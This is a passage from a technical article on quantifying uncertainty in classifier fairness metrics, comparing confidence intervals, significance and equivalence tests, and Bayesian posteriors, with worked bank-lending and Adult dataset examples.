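A defender of averaging can reply that these objections apply only to averaging absolute values. Keeping the sign removes the bias in the two-group case and shows when the direction of the gap is uncertain. *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024) reports a classifier whose TPR gap between men and women was negative for surgeons in most small samples but positive in some, a reversal that absolute gaps would have hidden. More test cases also help, because the inflation is proportional to σ. Having four times as many people in each group halves σ, so the 0.056 in the example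 falls to 0.028.

The reply is right about the bias, but signed averages also have limits. If half the classifiers produced by a training method truly favoured older applicants by 10 points and the other half favoured younger ones by 10 points, the signed average would be zero even though every classifier was unfair. The spread of the signed gaps would show this, so a researcher has to report it too. And if all the runs re-split one dataset, their signed average keeps the error that comes from which people happen to be in that dataset. This error was about 4 points in the German Credit example.

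## The case for confidence intervals and significance tests

Frequentist methods can estimate the sampling error that remains after averaging over splits, without new data. They treat the true gap between groups as a fixed but unknown number and calculate how much the measured gap would vary over repeated samples from the same population. Researchers who prefer these methods point out that they need no prior and have known long-run error rates. For example, when there is no difference, a test at the 5% level gives a false alarm about 5% of the time.

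### What a confidence interval and a p-value mean

Classifier A in the bank example had an equal-opportunity gap of 0.121 with a standard error of 0.075. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from −0.025 to 0.268. The 95% describes the method rather than this one interval. Greenland, Senn and colleagues explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (2016) that if researchers calculate many such intervals and the assumptions behind them hold, 95% of the intervals will on average contain the true value.

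A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as far from a null hypothesis as the observed one, if that hypothesis is true. The null hypothesis is usually that the true gap is zero. A's gap has a p-value of 0.10, so a classifier with equal true positive rates would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, in about one test set in ten. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value is at most 0.05, so A's gap is not significant.

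Greenland and colleagues stress that a p-value depends on every assumption behind the calculation, not only on the null hypothesis. In a fairness audit, one assumption is that the test cases are a random sample of the people the classifier will be used on. The German Credit dataset has a surplus of bad risks, so an interval based on it describes a population with the same surplus. Another assumption is that the researcher did not pick the metric after seeing which one gave a small p-value.

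### Intervals for disparate impact

Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2018), in *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning*, worked out intervals for several fairness metrics, including disparate impact, the ratio of the two groups' shares labelled positive. A ratio of two noisy shares has no simple exact variance. They therefore used the delta method, which replaces a curved function with a straight line close to the measured value, so that errors in the counts translate directly into an error in the ratio. For large samples, their result simplifies to:

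Standard error of R ≈ R × √[(1 − a)/(number of positives in the disadvantaged group) + (1 − b)/(number of positives in the other group)]

The ratio R = a/b divides the share of younger applicants labelled positive, a, by the share of older applicants labelled positive, b. Classifier A labels 41 of 60 younger applicants and 192 of 240 older ones positive, which gives a ratio of 0.854, with a standard error of 0.080 and a confidence interval from 0.70 to 1.01. The bank cannot rule out equal treatment or a ratio well below 0.8, the limit that many fairness papers take from US employment practice.

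Besse and colleagues found the same ambiguity in German Credit. With foreign origin as the sensitive attribute, the disparate impact in the data was 0.77, below the 0.8 threshold, but the confidence interval ran from 0.68 to 0.87. They concluded that the data do not establish discrimination. The interval does not rule it out either, so the verdict depends on who bears the burden of proof. Their formal test puts that burden on the user of the classifier. Its null hypothesis is a disparate impact of 0.8 or less, and the German Credit data would not be enough to reject it.

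Adult has a much larger sample, so its intervals are narrow enough to show a clear disparity. The share of women with a high income was 0.36 times the share of men, with an interval from 0.34 to 0.39. A logistic regression trained on the data had a disparate impact of 0.25, or 0.27 if it could not use the protected attributes. Besse and colleagues judged that change not significant because the intervals overlap. Checking for overlap is too crude if both classifiers were tested on the same people, because a test on the paired differences could detect a much smaller change.

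The bootstrap and the delta method give nearly the same interval for large samples. In *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020), 1,000 bootstrap samples of Adult gave an interval from 0.349 to 0.385, and the delta method, which took a single calculation, gave 0.349 to 0.384.

### A test that adapts to group size

In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues extended this approach to the demographic-parity gap and to small groups. They proved a central limit theorem for the gap, which means that the distribution of its error approaches a normal distribution as the sample grows. The variance has the same form as for the TPR gap, but it uses the share labelled positive instead of the true positive rate and counts all members of each group instead of only the actual positives. They also proved a general version for any smooth function of the confusion-matrix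 shares.

This result gives a Wald interval (the measured gap plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors) and a Wald test, which rejects equal treatment when the interval excludes zero. For classifier A, the gap of 0.117 has an interval from −0.011 to 0.245.

The Wald method can fail badly in small groups because it estimates the variance from the group's own rate. If nobody in a group gets a positive prediction, the estimated rate and variance are both zero. One group in the Adult test data consisted of two girls under 18 in the race category "Other". Their Wald interval ran from −0.204 to −0.192, which would count as firm evidence of discrimination even though it was based on only two people in that group. Bootstrapping gave the same interval because every resample of two identical predictions is the same.

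Ferrara and colleagues therefore count how many people are labelled positive and negative, both inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, they use the Wald test. Otherwise they use a Bayesian test, which calculates a credible interval from the counts and a flat prior. For the two girls, that interval runs from −0.190 to 0.488. Classifier A labels only 19 younger applicants negative, so the bank would also have to use the Bayesian test. For a group of 1,522 people, the two tests gave almost identical intervals.

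The choice of 30 as the cut-off makes little difference. Over all groups and 20 random splits of Adult, the procedure found 1,159 violations with a cut-off of one person per cell, 1,098 with ten and 1,097 with 30. These counts show that the two tests agree once cells are reasonably full, but not how often they are correct, since nobody knows which groups the classifier treats differently. A strict frequentist might also object to the flat prior. Fisher's exact test needs no prior and still works with small counts.

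Ferrara and colleagues compared their procedure with a fixed limit of 0.1 on the gap, using a standard tree-based classifier. Their test never found a violation in the small COMPAS group whose gap crossed the limit in about half of the splits. In a large Adult group, the test detected a gap that stayed under the limit. The test was not always steadier, since the results of both methods varied from split to split for another Adult group. Its consistency in small groups can also be due to a lack of data, because a test with too little data to detect anything will return "not significant" every time.

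The procedure also tests each group separately at the same significance level. COMPAS has up to 36 combinations of race, age band and sex, so even if a classifier treated them all alike, an auditor who tested each one at the 5% level could expect nearly two false alarms. Standard corrections for multiple tests reduce this number, but they make real disadvantages in small groups even harder to detect.

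### Groups too small to test

Some groups are so small that no result could be significant. Ferrara and colleagues call this the resolution limit. When 90% of the population gets a negative prediction, their test cannot detect that a group with fewer than 35 members is disadvantaged, even if every member gets a negative prediction.

A group without positive predictions has an empty cell, so the procedure uses the Bayesian test. With a flat prior, after n negative predictions and no positive ones, the probability that the group's true rate of positive predictions is 10% or more is 0.9ⁿ⁺¹. A two-sided 5% test requires this probability to be below 2.5%, which first happens at n = 35. A frequentist calculation gives almost the same answer. If the group had the same 10% rate as everyone else, the probability of 35 negative predictions in a row would be 0.9³⁵, or about 2.5%.

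Treating the population's rate as known, the same calculation gives the limit for other rates.

| Negative predictions in the population | Smallest group in which disadvantage is detectable |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 70% | 10 |
| 80% | 16 |
| 90% | 35 |
| 95% | 71 |

Groups of these sizes are large enough to detect only the most extreme disadvantage. If 10% of the population got a positive prediction but only 5% of the group did, the group would need roughly 240 members for an 80% chance of a significant result.

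A fixed threshold ignores group size. The best-known example is the four-fifths rule, under which a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate counts as a sign of adverse impact. The rule comes from US hiring guidelines. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that these guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law, and a proposal to rescind them has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Fairness researchers also apply the rule inconsistently. Besse and colleagues apply it to the ratio of selection rates, as the guidelines do, while Ferrara and colleagues describe it as a limit of 0.2 on the difference. If one group has a 5% selection rate and the others have 10%, the ratio is 0.5, which fails the first version, but the difference is only 0.05, which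 passes the second.

Suppose a classifier approves 60% of applicants outside the group being checked. If that group has ten applicants and four are approved, the ratio of approval rates is 0.67, which fails the four-fifths rule, although chance could easily explain the result. If the group has 10,000 applicants and 4,900 are approved, the ratio is 0.82, which passes, although the group's approval rate is about 22 standard errors below 60%. A test of whether the difference in approval rates is zero would flag the larger group but not the smaller one. Unlike the four-fifths rule, however, that test doesn't set how large a disparity has to be before it matters. Testing whether the ratio is below 0.8, as Besse and colleagues did with German Credit, takes both the size of the disparity and the noise into account.

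### The objection that p-values answer the wrong question

Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016), in *Time for a Change*, argue that researchers should stop using significance tests to compare classifiers. Their main complaint is that researchers want to know the probability that one classifier is better than another, but a p-value gives only the probability of the data if the classifiers were equal.

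A test's false-alarm rate can differ greatly from the share of its significant results that are wrong. Suppose researchers test 100 new debiasing methods, of which ten are fairer than the baseline, and the test detects five of those ten. At the 5% level, it also gives 4.5 false alarms on average among the other 90. Nearly half of the significant results are then wrong, even though the test's false-alarm rate is exactly 5%.

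Benavoli and colleagues also point out that no two classifiers have exactly the same accuracy, so with enough data a researcher can make even a trivial difference significant. The same applies to fairness gaps. If a classifier labels about half of the people in each group positive, a demographic-parity gap of one percentage point becomes significant with about 19,200 people per group.

Their example compares two classifiers on a hepatitis dataset. The p-value was 0.077 with 15 cross-validation results and 0.048 with 100, although nearly all the differences in accuracy were below one percentage point. The extra results came from repeating cross-validation on the same patients, so the example provides little evidence about the effect of adding patients. But it shows how a negligible difference can become statistically significant at the 5% level.

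A large p-value is just as easy to misread. Comparisons of the same classifiers on two other datasets gave p-values of 0.62 and 0.60. On one dataset, practically all the differences were below one point, so the classifiers were probably equivalent, but on the other the differences varied too much to tell whether they were.

Benavoli and colleagues compared five classifiers in pairs on 54 datasets, which made 540 comparisons. They applied both a significance test and a Bayesian analysis, counting differences of less than one point as ties. Of the 199 significant results, the Bayesian analysis confirmed 142 as real differences with at least 95% probability, left 51 undecided and identified six as ties. Of the 341 results that were not significant, it identified 74 as ties and left 267 undecided. Only 3% of the significant results were therefore clearly trivial. The more common problem was that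 a non-significant result could not show whether the classifiers were equivalent or the data were inconclusive.

### Effect sizes, equivalence tests and error rates

Defenders of significance tests reply that these are faults in how people use the tests. Mayo and Hand (2022), in *Statistical significance and its critics*, agree that a p-value is not the probability of a hypothesis, and they want researchers to consider which effect sizes a significant result supports. They also note that the null hypothesis doesn't have to be zero effect. In one Covid-19 vaccine trial, the null hypothesis was that efficacy did not exceed 30%. A fairness auditor can likewise test whether a gap exceeds five points, so that more data won't turn a one-point gap into a violation.

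Equivalence tests deal with results that are not significant. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends using two one-sided tests. The researcher first sets bounds within which a difference is too small to matter, then tests whether the true difference lies above the upper bound and whether it lies below the lower one. Rejecting both at the 5% level shows that the difference is negligible, and this happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies within the bounds. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) adds that a difference can be both significant and negligible, and that researchers should state and justify their bounds.

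Suppose the bank decides that gaps of up to 0.05 in either direction are acceptable. Classifier B has an equal-opportunity gap of 0.029, but its 90% interval runs from −0.085 to 0.142, so the bank can't claim that B is fair by this standard. With the same rates and the same mix of applicants, the bank would need to test about 8,500 people instead of 300 for the interval to fit within ±0.05.

Equivalence tests address much of the criticism in *Time for a Change* without a prior. Benavoli and colleagues show that, with a suitable prior, their posterior is numerically identical to the distribution behind the corresponding significance test. Much of what their analysis adds therefore comes from deciding which differences are too small to matter, which frequentists can also do. Their rule for declaring a tie is only slightly stricter than an equivalence test, because it allows 5% for the two tails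 beyond the bounds combined, whereas the equivalence test allows 5% for each.

Frequentist methods also have the advantage that their error rates hold whatever the true gap is, which is not automatically true of a posterior. Mayo and Hand argue that these rates show what a test can detect. In their view, data support a claim only if the test would probably have exposed flaws in the claim if there were any. This is a useful way to interpret the resolution limit. If 90% of people get a negative prediction, a group of 20 cannot fail the test for disadvantage, so passing it is no evidence that the classifier treats the group fairly.

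The Wald test's error rate, however, is only approximate, and it holds for one classifier, one metric and one group chosen in advance. People also misread correctly computed results. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, from students to statisticians. Participants in all groups misread p-values, often as probabilities of hypotheses. Confidence intervals prevented some of these mistakes, but error rates remained high, and many participants thought a 95% interval had a 95% probability of containing the true value. A bank manager who asks how likely it is that B is fairer than A wants a probability of this kind, which frequentist methods do not provide.

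## The case for a posterior distribution over metrics

A posterior distribution does provide such probabilities. Given the researcher's one test set, it assigns probabilities to the possible values of the true gap. For classifier A in the bank example, it gives a probability of about 97% that the true positive rate (TPR) is higher among older applicants than among younger ones. To get these probabilities, the researcher has to accept a prior and a model of how the test counts arise.

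### An unknown rate and the evidence about it

Barrainkua and colleagues treat accuracy and fairness metrics as random variables, whose probabilities describe what is known about each metric from the test counts. A finished classifier has a single, fixed TPR among all the younger people who might apply to the bank, but nobody knows what it is, because the bank has tested A on only 35 younger good risks.

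A approved 27 of those 35 people. If its true rate were θ, the probability of 27 approvals and eight rejections would be proportional to θ²⁷(1 − θ)⁸. A rate of 0.77 makes this result about ten times as probable as a rate of 0.60 does. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should therefore consider 0.77 ten times as likely afterwards. Applying the same reasoning to every rate between 0 and 1, with a flat prior, gives a beta distribution, which statisticians write as Beta(28, 9). Its two parameters are the numbers of approvals and rejections, each plus one. For any Beta(a, b):

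Mean = a/(a + b)

Variance = ab/[(a + b)²(a + b + 1)]

The younger group's TPR therefore has a posterior mean of 0.757 and a standard deviation of 0.070.

This calculation still works when a classifier makes no mistakes and the Wald interval shrinks to a single point. Tötsch and Hoffmann (2020), in *Classifier uncertainty*, give the example of a published method for judging the purity of cocaine samples. It recognised all 26 high-purity samples in its test set, a TPR of 100%, but the 95% posterior interval starts at 89%. It also recognised six of the eight low-purity samples, a rate of 75% with an interval from 43% to 95%. A court relying on the method could have used that range to judge the risk of a wrongful conviction.

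Tötsch and Hoffmann calculated such intervals for 24 published classifiers from chemistry, biology and medicine, with test sets of 8 to 350 cases. Many of the intervals were more than 20 percentage points wide, and some were more than 60. Only one of the classifiers had been published with confidence intervals. Tötsch and Hoffmann found the classifiers through an image search, so the sample may not be representative.

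### From single scores to the whole confusion matrix

Researchers calculated posteriors for ordinary performance scores before they did so for fairness. Ji and colleagues cite earlier work by Cyril Goutte and Eric Gaussier, who did this in 2005 for precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) and recall (another name for the TPR). In *A Bayesian interpretation of the confusion matrix*, Caelen (2017) modelled all four of the matrix's counts together, which gives a distribution for any score calculated from them.

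In 2020, Ji and colleagues applied the simpler beta model to gaps between groups. They gave each group's rate its own beta posterior, then repeatedly drew one value from each and subtracted, because the difference between two beta-distributed rates generally has no simple formula. They also used the draws to estimate the probability that the gap is negligible. For the Portuguese bank's customers, they reported a probability of 0.87 that a classifier's accuracy differed by less than two percentage points between age groups. That figure came from an extended model that combined 20 labelled cases with thousands of unlabelled ones.

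In the first version of their proposal, *Uncertainty in Fairness Assessment*, Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2023) pointed out that separate beta distributions do not show how accuracy and fairness vary together. They therefore combined the two ideas by giving each sensitive group its own version of Caelen's model.

Other researchers have since used the same model for different purposes. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* uses it in a Bayesian test for small groups, but the four counts in that test leave out the actual outcomes, so accuracy and TPR can't be computed from them. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) applies it to a classifier that sorts weld radiographs into four damage states. The classifier was tested on 246 radiographs, and the posterior is used to assess whether relying on it is safe enough. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) uses the model to score language models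 that answer each question several times.

*B-Fair* (2026) applies a similar approach to fairness across places. It repeatedly calculates its own measure of unfairness from posterior draws of people's adjusted features and of the local share of a protected group. The results form a posterior for unfairness, which an auditor can use to find the probability that it exceeds a given limit.

### One hold-out test, step by step

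The procedure of Barrainkua and colleagues starts with a multinomial model. A randomly chosen member of a group falls into one of the four cells of the confusion matrix (true positive, false negative, false positive or true negative), with fixed but unknown probabilities that add up to 1. The test counts for the 60 younger applicants are then like the results of rolling an uneven four-sided die 60 times.

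The prior for the four probabilities is a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to more than two categories. Barrainkua and colleagues use Dirichlet(1, 1, 1, 1), under which every possible set of four probabilities is equally likely. They add the test counts to these four ones to get the posterior, so the prior has the same effect as one imaginary person in each cell. Under this prior, every TPR is also equally likely, but accuracy within a group is more likely to be near 50% than near 0% or 100%. Using other common priors made little difference in their experiments.

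The table below shows the results for classifier A, with the counts in the order TP, FN, FP, TN.

| | Older applicants | Younger applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Test counts | 150, 18, 42, 30 | 27, 8, 14, 11 |
| Posterior for the four probabilities | Dirichlet(151, 19, 43, 31) | Dirichlet(28, 9, 15, 12) |
| Posterior for the TPR | Beta(151, 19) | Beta(28, 9) |
| Mean TPR | 0.888 | 0.757 |
| Standard deviation of the TPR | 0.024 | 0.070 |

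The last steps use random draws, which a computer repeats thousands of times:

1. Draw a set of four probabilities for each group from its posterior.
2. Use these probabilities to draw a new confusion matrix for each group, with as many people as the group had in the test.
3. Calculate all the metrics from the new matrices.

Suppose the first step gives older applicants the probabilities 0.60, 0.09, 0.18 and 0.13, and younger applicants 0.47, 0.12, 0.22 and 0.19. The underlying true positive rates are 0.60/0.69 = 0.870 and 0.47/0.59 = 0.797, a gap of 0.073. The second step might produce 141 true positives and 24 false negatives among 240 older applicants, and 30 true positives and 6 false negatives among 60 younger ones. The true positive rates in these new matrices are 0.855 and 0.833, a gap of 0.021 (computed from the unrounded rates).

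A researcher who wants to know the true gap can skip the second step and calculate the metrics directly from the probabilities. For A, this gives an equal-opportunity gap with a mean of 0.131 and a standard deviation of 0.074. The shortest interval that holds 95% of the probability is about −0.01 to 0.28. The mean is slightly larger than the measured gap of 0.121 because the prior pulls both rates towards 50%, and pulls the younger group's rate further because that group is smaller.

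The Wald interval for the same gap ran from −0.025 to 0.268, so the two methods nearly agree. The posterior also gives the probability that A meets the bank's standard. If the bank accepts gaps of up to 0.05 in either direction, that probability is about 13%.

The 97% probability that A favours older applicants is compatible with the non-significant p-value of 0.10. That p-value counts large gaps in both directions, so half of it, 0.05, is the better comparison with the 3% probability that A favours younger applicants. The remaining difference comes from the prior and from the lopsided shape of the posterior.

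A posterior interval has no guaranteed error rate, so Ji and colleagues tested theirs in 2020. They drew 1,000 small samples from each of several test sets and counted how often the 95% interval contained the gap in the full test set. The beta model's intervals contained it in 96.4% to 100% of samples with ten labelled cases, depending on the dataset and sensitive attribute, and in 93.1% to 98.3% of samples with 100 cases. The intervals therefore contained the gap about as often as they should, or were somewhat too wide. For German Credit, the small test set again makes the result look better than it is.

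The posterior mean is hardly more accurate than the plain gap unless the sample is tiny. For the TPR gap in German Credit, it reduced the average error from 8.9 to 8.0 points with 100 labelled cases and made no difference with 200. The posterior's advantage is that it shows how large the error might be.

### The true rate and the next test score

With the second step included, the draws describe the gap the bank might measure if it tested A on another 300 applicants with the same age mix. This gap is harder to predict than the true gap because the new test adds its own sampling error.

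| | True gap | Gap in another test of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.131 | 0.131 |
| Standard deviation | 0.074 | 0.106 |
| 95% interval | −0.01 to 0.28 | −0.07 to 0.34 |
| Probability that younger applicants have the higher TPR | 3% | 10% |

Tötsch and Hoffmann worked out how much variance the second step adds. For the share of a group that falls into one cell of the matrix, with N people in the original test and M in the new one:

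Variance of the new share = [1 + (N + 4)/M] × variance of the underlying probability

The 4 is the number of imaginary people in the prior. When the new test is the same size as the old one, the factor is slightly more than 2. The variance of A's TPR gap grows by nearly the same factor, so the gap's standard deviation grows by a factor of about 1.4. With ten times as many people in the new test, the standard deviation would fall from 0.106 to 0.078, close to the 0.074 for the true gap.

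Caelen also drew new matrices, and Tötsch and Hoffmann call this approach flawed if the aim is to find the true value of a metric. They illustrate this with a classifier tested on one person, whom it labels correctly. Each new matrix also contains one person, so its accuracy is either 0 or 1. With the flat prior, 40% of the new matrices have an accuracy of 0, but the classifier's true accuracy cannot be 0 because it has already been right once.

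They consider the same step "extremely useful" for a different question, which is whether other researchers would get a similar score on their own data. A bank that wants to know whether A disadvantages younger applicants should therefore use the narrower distribution. To predict the result of a regulator's repeat test on 300 new people, it should use the wider one. That test would have a 10% chance of showing a higher TPR for younger applicants, although the chance that A really favours them is only 3%.

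Barrainkua and colleagues include the second step in both versions of their paper, but their stated aims suit different distributions. The 2023 version aims to describe how a classifier behaves "on the whole population", which calls for the narrower distribution. In 2024, they judge their posteriors by how well they match scores from repeated evaluations. The wider distribution is closer to that purpose, although repeated cross-validation reuses the same people while the second step simulates new ones.

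### Joint and marginal posteriors

Each repetition of the procedure calculates one value for every metric from a single draw. If the researcher stores these values as a row in a table, each metric's column is a sample from its marginal posterior, and the complete rows are a sample from the joint posterior. The joint posterior shows which values occur together, and shuffling the columns separately would lose this information.

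Accuracy and the equal-opportunity gap depend on some of the same counts, since each true positive raises both accuracy and its group's TPR. For classifier A, overall accuracy has a posterior mean of 0.722 and a standard deviation of 0.025, and its correlation with the gap is only −0.13. The correlation is weak because two effects partly cancel. If A's TPR is higher than measured among older applicants, accuracy and the gap are both larger, but if it is higher among younger applicants, accuracy is larger and the gap is smaller. The correlation between the gap and accuracy among younger applicants alone is −0.63.

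The equal-opportunity gap and the demographic-parity gap are more strongly correlated, at 0.68. Suppose the bank wants both to be within 0.05 of zero. Under the marginal posteriors, A has about a 13% chance of meeting the first standard and a 12% chance of meeting the second. If the gaps were independent, its chance of meeting both would be less than 2%, but under the joint posterior it is about 6%. The same method gives the joint distribution of the differences between A and B, which the bank needs to choose between them.

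The TPR and the false positive rate (FPR) are independent under this model. The TPR depends only on how the classifier divides the good risks, and the FPR only on how it divides the bad ones. *Multivariate beta distribution* (Gundersen, 2020) describes the property behind this: when one category is removed from a Dirichlet distribution, the proportions among the rest again follow a Dirichlet distribution. For equalized odds, the bank can therefore multiply the marginal probabilities. A's FPR gap has a posterior mean of 0.026 and a standard deviation of 0.110. The probability that it is within 0.05 of zero is 34%, so the probability that the TPR and FPR gaps are both that small is 0.13 × 0.34, or about 4%.

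Barrainkua and colleagues state this rule too broadly when they write that metrics are independent if they use distinct counts. The share of all younger applicants who are true positives and the share who are true negatives use distinct counts, but together with the shares of false positives and false negatives they must add up to 1. If one of these four shares is larger than measured, the others tend to be smaller. The rule holds for TPR and FPR because each is a proportion within its own outcome class.

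A researcher can also get a joint distribution of the metrics from the bootstrap, by resampling the test applicants and calculating all the metrics from each resample. The Bayesian model still has an advantage when a cell is empty, because it allows for outcomes that the test set did not contain.

### What the model assumes

The posterior is only as reliable as the assumptions behind the multinomial model, and the width of the interval does not reflect uncertainty about those assumptions.

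The model assumes that the test cases are independent. If the bank's file contained two near-identical applications from every household, the counts would double and the posterior standard deviation would shrink by a factor of about 1.4, even though the second applications would add almost no information.

It also assumes that the labels are correct. Classifier A rejected eight younger applicants who were labelled good risks. If two of them had defaulted but the bank had wrongly recorded them as good risks, A's TPR among younger applicants would be 27/33 = 0.818, and the measured gap would shrink from 0.121 to 0.075. This change is more than half a posterior standard deviation, and collecting more test cases with the same kind of error would not reveal the mislabelling.

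As with confidence intervals, the test cases must also come from the population the bank cares about. Ji and colleagues add that this population may differ from the one the training data came from. Some metrics depend on this assumption more than others. Suppose 90% of the bank's real applicants in both age groups were good risks, and A's error rates for good and bad risks in each group were the same as in the test. Its expected TPR gap would stay at 0.131, but its expected accuracy would rise from 0.722 to 0.818.

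Tötsch and Hoffmann designed their model with such differences in mind. They use three separate beta distributions, for the share of actual positives, the TPR and the true negative rate, so a researcher can replace the first without changing the other two. With flat priors, their posteriors for TPR and FPR match those from Dirichlet(1, 1, 1, 1). The two models then differ only in the prior for the share of actual positives, which is flat in theirs and favours values near one half in the Dirichlet version. Their model also suits a test set in which the researcher fixed the numbers of good and bad risks in advance.

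Finally, the model describes a fixed classifier. The posterior for A shows how A would do on new applicants, but not how much the results would change if the bank retrained A. The same is true of many frequentist intervals. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), which tests fairness corrections for early-warning systems that vendors control, resamples the test set 5,000 times while keeping each method's learned parameters fixed, and states that its intervals therefore exclude retraining variability.

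One of its smallest groups, 42 people of unknown gender, had a TPR of 0.667 with a bootstrap interval from 0.44 to 0.88. The published rates imply 12 true positives and six false negatives, and a flat prior with these counts gives an interval from about 0.43 to 0.84. The intervals are similar because both methods measure the uncertainty that comes from testing a finished classifier on a limited number of people. Tötsch and Hoffmann warn that their posteriors cover only this uncertainty and are therefore "probably often too optimistic".

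## Comparing two methods on accuracy and fairness together

To choose between classifiers A and B, the bank subtracts one classifier's posterior draws from the other's, which gives probabilities for the differences in accuracy and fairness. It must also decide how large a difference must be to matter, and how to choose when one classifier is more accurate and the other is fairer.

### Differences too small to matter

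A region of practical equivalence is the range of differences that the researcher declares too small to matter. *Making 'null effects' informative* treats it as identical to the bounds of an equivalence test. In *Rejecting or Accepting Parameter Values in Bayesian Estimation*, the psychologist John Kruschke bases a decision rule on this region and the 95% highest density interval, the shortest interval that holds 95% of the posterior probability. The researcher concludes that the two methods really differ if the whole interval lies outside the region, treats them as equivalent if the whole interval lies inside it, and stays undecided otherwise.

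Benavoli and colleagues instead calculate how much posterior probability lies below, inside and above the region, which for accuracy runs from −0.01 to 0.01. On one dataset, they compared naive Bayes with a related classifier called AODE and found a probability of 0.835 that AODE was more accurate. With the region added, the probability was 0.788 that AODE was better by more than 0.01, 0.086 that the two were equivalent, and 0.126 that naive Bayes was better by more than 0.01.

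They also show which losses would justify their threshold of 0.95 for drawing a conclusion. Suppose a wrong conclusion has a loss of 20 and drawing no conclusion has a loss of 1. A conclusion with probability p of being right has an expected loss of 20(1 − p), which is less than 1 only if p is above 0.95. If a wrong conclusion had a loss of only 2, the threshold would be 0.5.

### Five outcomes for two metrics

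Barrainkua and colleagues extend the region of practical equivalence to several metrics by giving each metric its own margin. For accuracy and the equal-opportunity gap, each possible difference between A and B is a point (x, y), where x is B's accuracy minus A's and y is A's gap minus B's, so positive values favour B. The region is a small rectangle around (0, 0).

| Outcome | Where the differences lie |
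|---|---|
| Equivalent | x and y are both within their margins |
| B practically better | B is ahead by more than the margin on at least one metric and not behind by more than the margin on the other |
| A practically better | The same, with A and B swapped |
| B more accurate, A fairer | x favours B and y favours A, both by more than the margin |
| A more accurate, B fairer | x favours A and y favours B, both by more than the margin |

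B wins in the upper right corner of the plane. It also wins in the strip directly above the rectangle, where it is fairer and about equally accurate, and in the strip directly to the right of the rectangle, where it is more accurate and about equally fair. A wins in the lower left corner and in the strips directly below and to the left of the rectangle. The other two corners are trade-offs, where one method is fairer and the other is more accurate.

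A classifier can therefore be "practically better" even if it is slightly worse on one metric. With margins of 0.01, B would be practically better than A if its fairness gap were 0.05 smaller and its accuracy 0.009 lower.

Another weakness of the definition is that, when gaps keep their sign, a gap of −0.10, which favours younger applicants, counts as better than a gap of zero. A bank that wants equal treatment should compare absolute gaps, calculated separately for each draw.

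### Why separate comparisons are not enough

Suppose the bank first compares A and B one metric at a time, using signed gaps, no region of practical equivalence and independent draws for the two classifiers. B has the smaller gap with a probability of about 0.81 and the higher accuracy with a probability of about 0.53. (With absolute gaps, the first figure would be about 0.79.)

These two figures only tell us that the probability that B is better on both accuracy and fairness is between 0.34 (0.81 + 0.53 − 1) and 0.53. If it were 0.53, B would be fairer whenever it was more accurate. If it were 0.34, B would be more accurate whenever A was fairer.

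The joint posterior gives a probability of about 0.44. Multiplying the two separate probabilities gives 0.43, which is close because the correlation between the two differences is only 0.08. But the bank needs the joint posterior to know that the correlation is this weak.

The next table shows how the probabilities of the five outcomes change with the margin, which is the same for both metrics.

| Outcome | No margin | Margin of 0.01 | Margin of 0.05 |
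|---|---|---|---|
| B practically better | 44% | 53% | 63% |
| A practically better | 10% | 12% | 10% |
| Equivalent | – | 1% | 22% |
| A more accurate, B fairer | 37% | 27% | 4% |
| B more accurate, A fairer | 9% | 6% | 1% |

(The percentages may not add up to 100 because of rounding.)

All three columns use the same posterior, so B's chance of winning rises from 44% to 63% only because the bank ignores larger differences, which turns most trade-offs into wins or ties. No outcome has a probability close to 95%, so a bank that followed Benavoli and colleagues' rule would draw no conclusion. If a wrong choice were only twice as bad as not choosing, the bank would pick B with either of the two margins.

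### Three comparisons on Adult Income

In 2024, Barrainkua and colleagues applied their method to three pairs of classifiers on the Adult Income dataset. They used its ready-made test set, with sex as the sensitive attribute and a margin of 0.01 for both accuracy and the equal-opportunity gap. Their 2023 version used the same pairs, scores and margin, but a classifier won only if it was ahead on both metrics and outside the region of practical equivalence. Comparing the two versions helps separate the effect of the margin from that of the posterior.

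| Classifiers | Accuracy | Gap | Probability that the first wins, 2023 rule | Probability that the first wins, 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-linear SVM against fair empirical risk minimisation | 0.84 against 0.83 | 0.07 against 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Linear fair empirical risk minimisation against linear SVM | 0.801 against 0.805 | 0.01 against 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.77 |
| Linear SVM against non-linear SVM with post-processing | 0.805 against 0.805 | 0.05 against 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.93 |

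In the first comparison, the non-linear SVM scores better on both accuracy and fairness. It still wins if the margin reduces its lead in accuracy to a tie, because it leads by 0.02 in fairness. But the posterior probability that the SVM is practically better is only 0.54, so a reader who saw only the plain scores would be far too confident in the result.

In the second comparison, the fair method has a smaller gap, and its accuracy is only 0.004 lower, which is within the margin. Anyone who applied that margin to the plain scores would call the fair method practically better without needing a posterior. The scores look like a trade-off only when the margin is ignored. Barrainkua and colleagues, however, present the probability of 0.77 as a case in which allowing for uncertainty changes the conclusion.

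The posterior gives that verdict a probability of 0.77 rather than certainty. The remaining 0.23 covers cases in which the fair method's true loss of accuracy is more than 0.01, or its advantage in fairness is too small to matter. Even with 16,281 test cases, the difference between the two accuracies has a standard error of about 0.0044 if they are treated as independent, which leaves roughly a 9% chance that the true loss is more than 0.01.

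In the third comparison, the linear SVM has the same accuracy as its rival and a much smaller gap. Its probability of winning is 0.30 in the 2023 version, which presents this as a correction to the plain scores, and 0.93 in the 2024 version, which presents it as confirmation of them. The scores are the same in both versions, so most of the change must come from how the rule treats near-ties in accuracy. Under the 2023 rule, a much fairer classifier did not count as the winner if it was even slightly less accurate.

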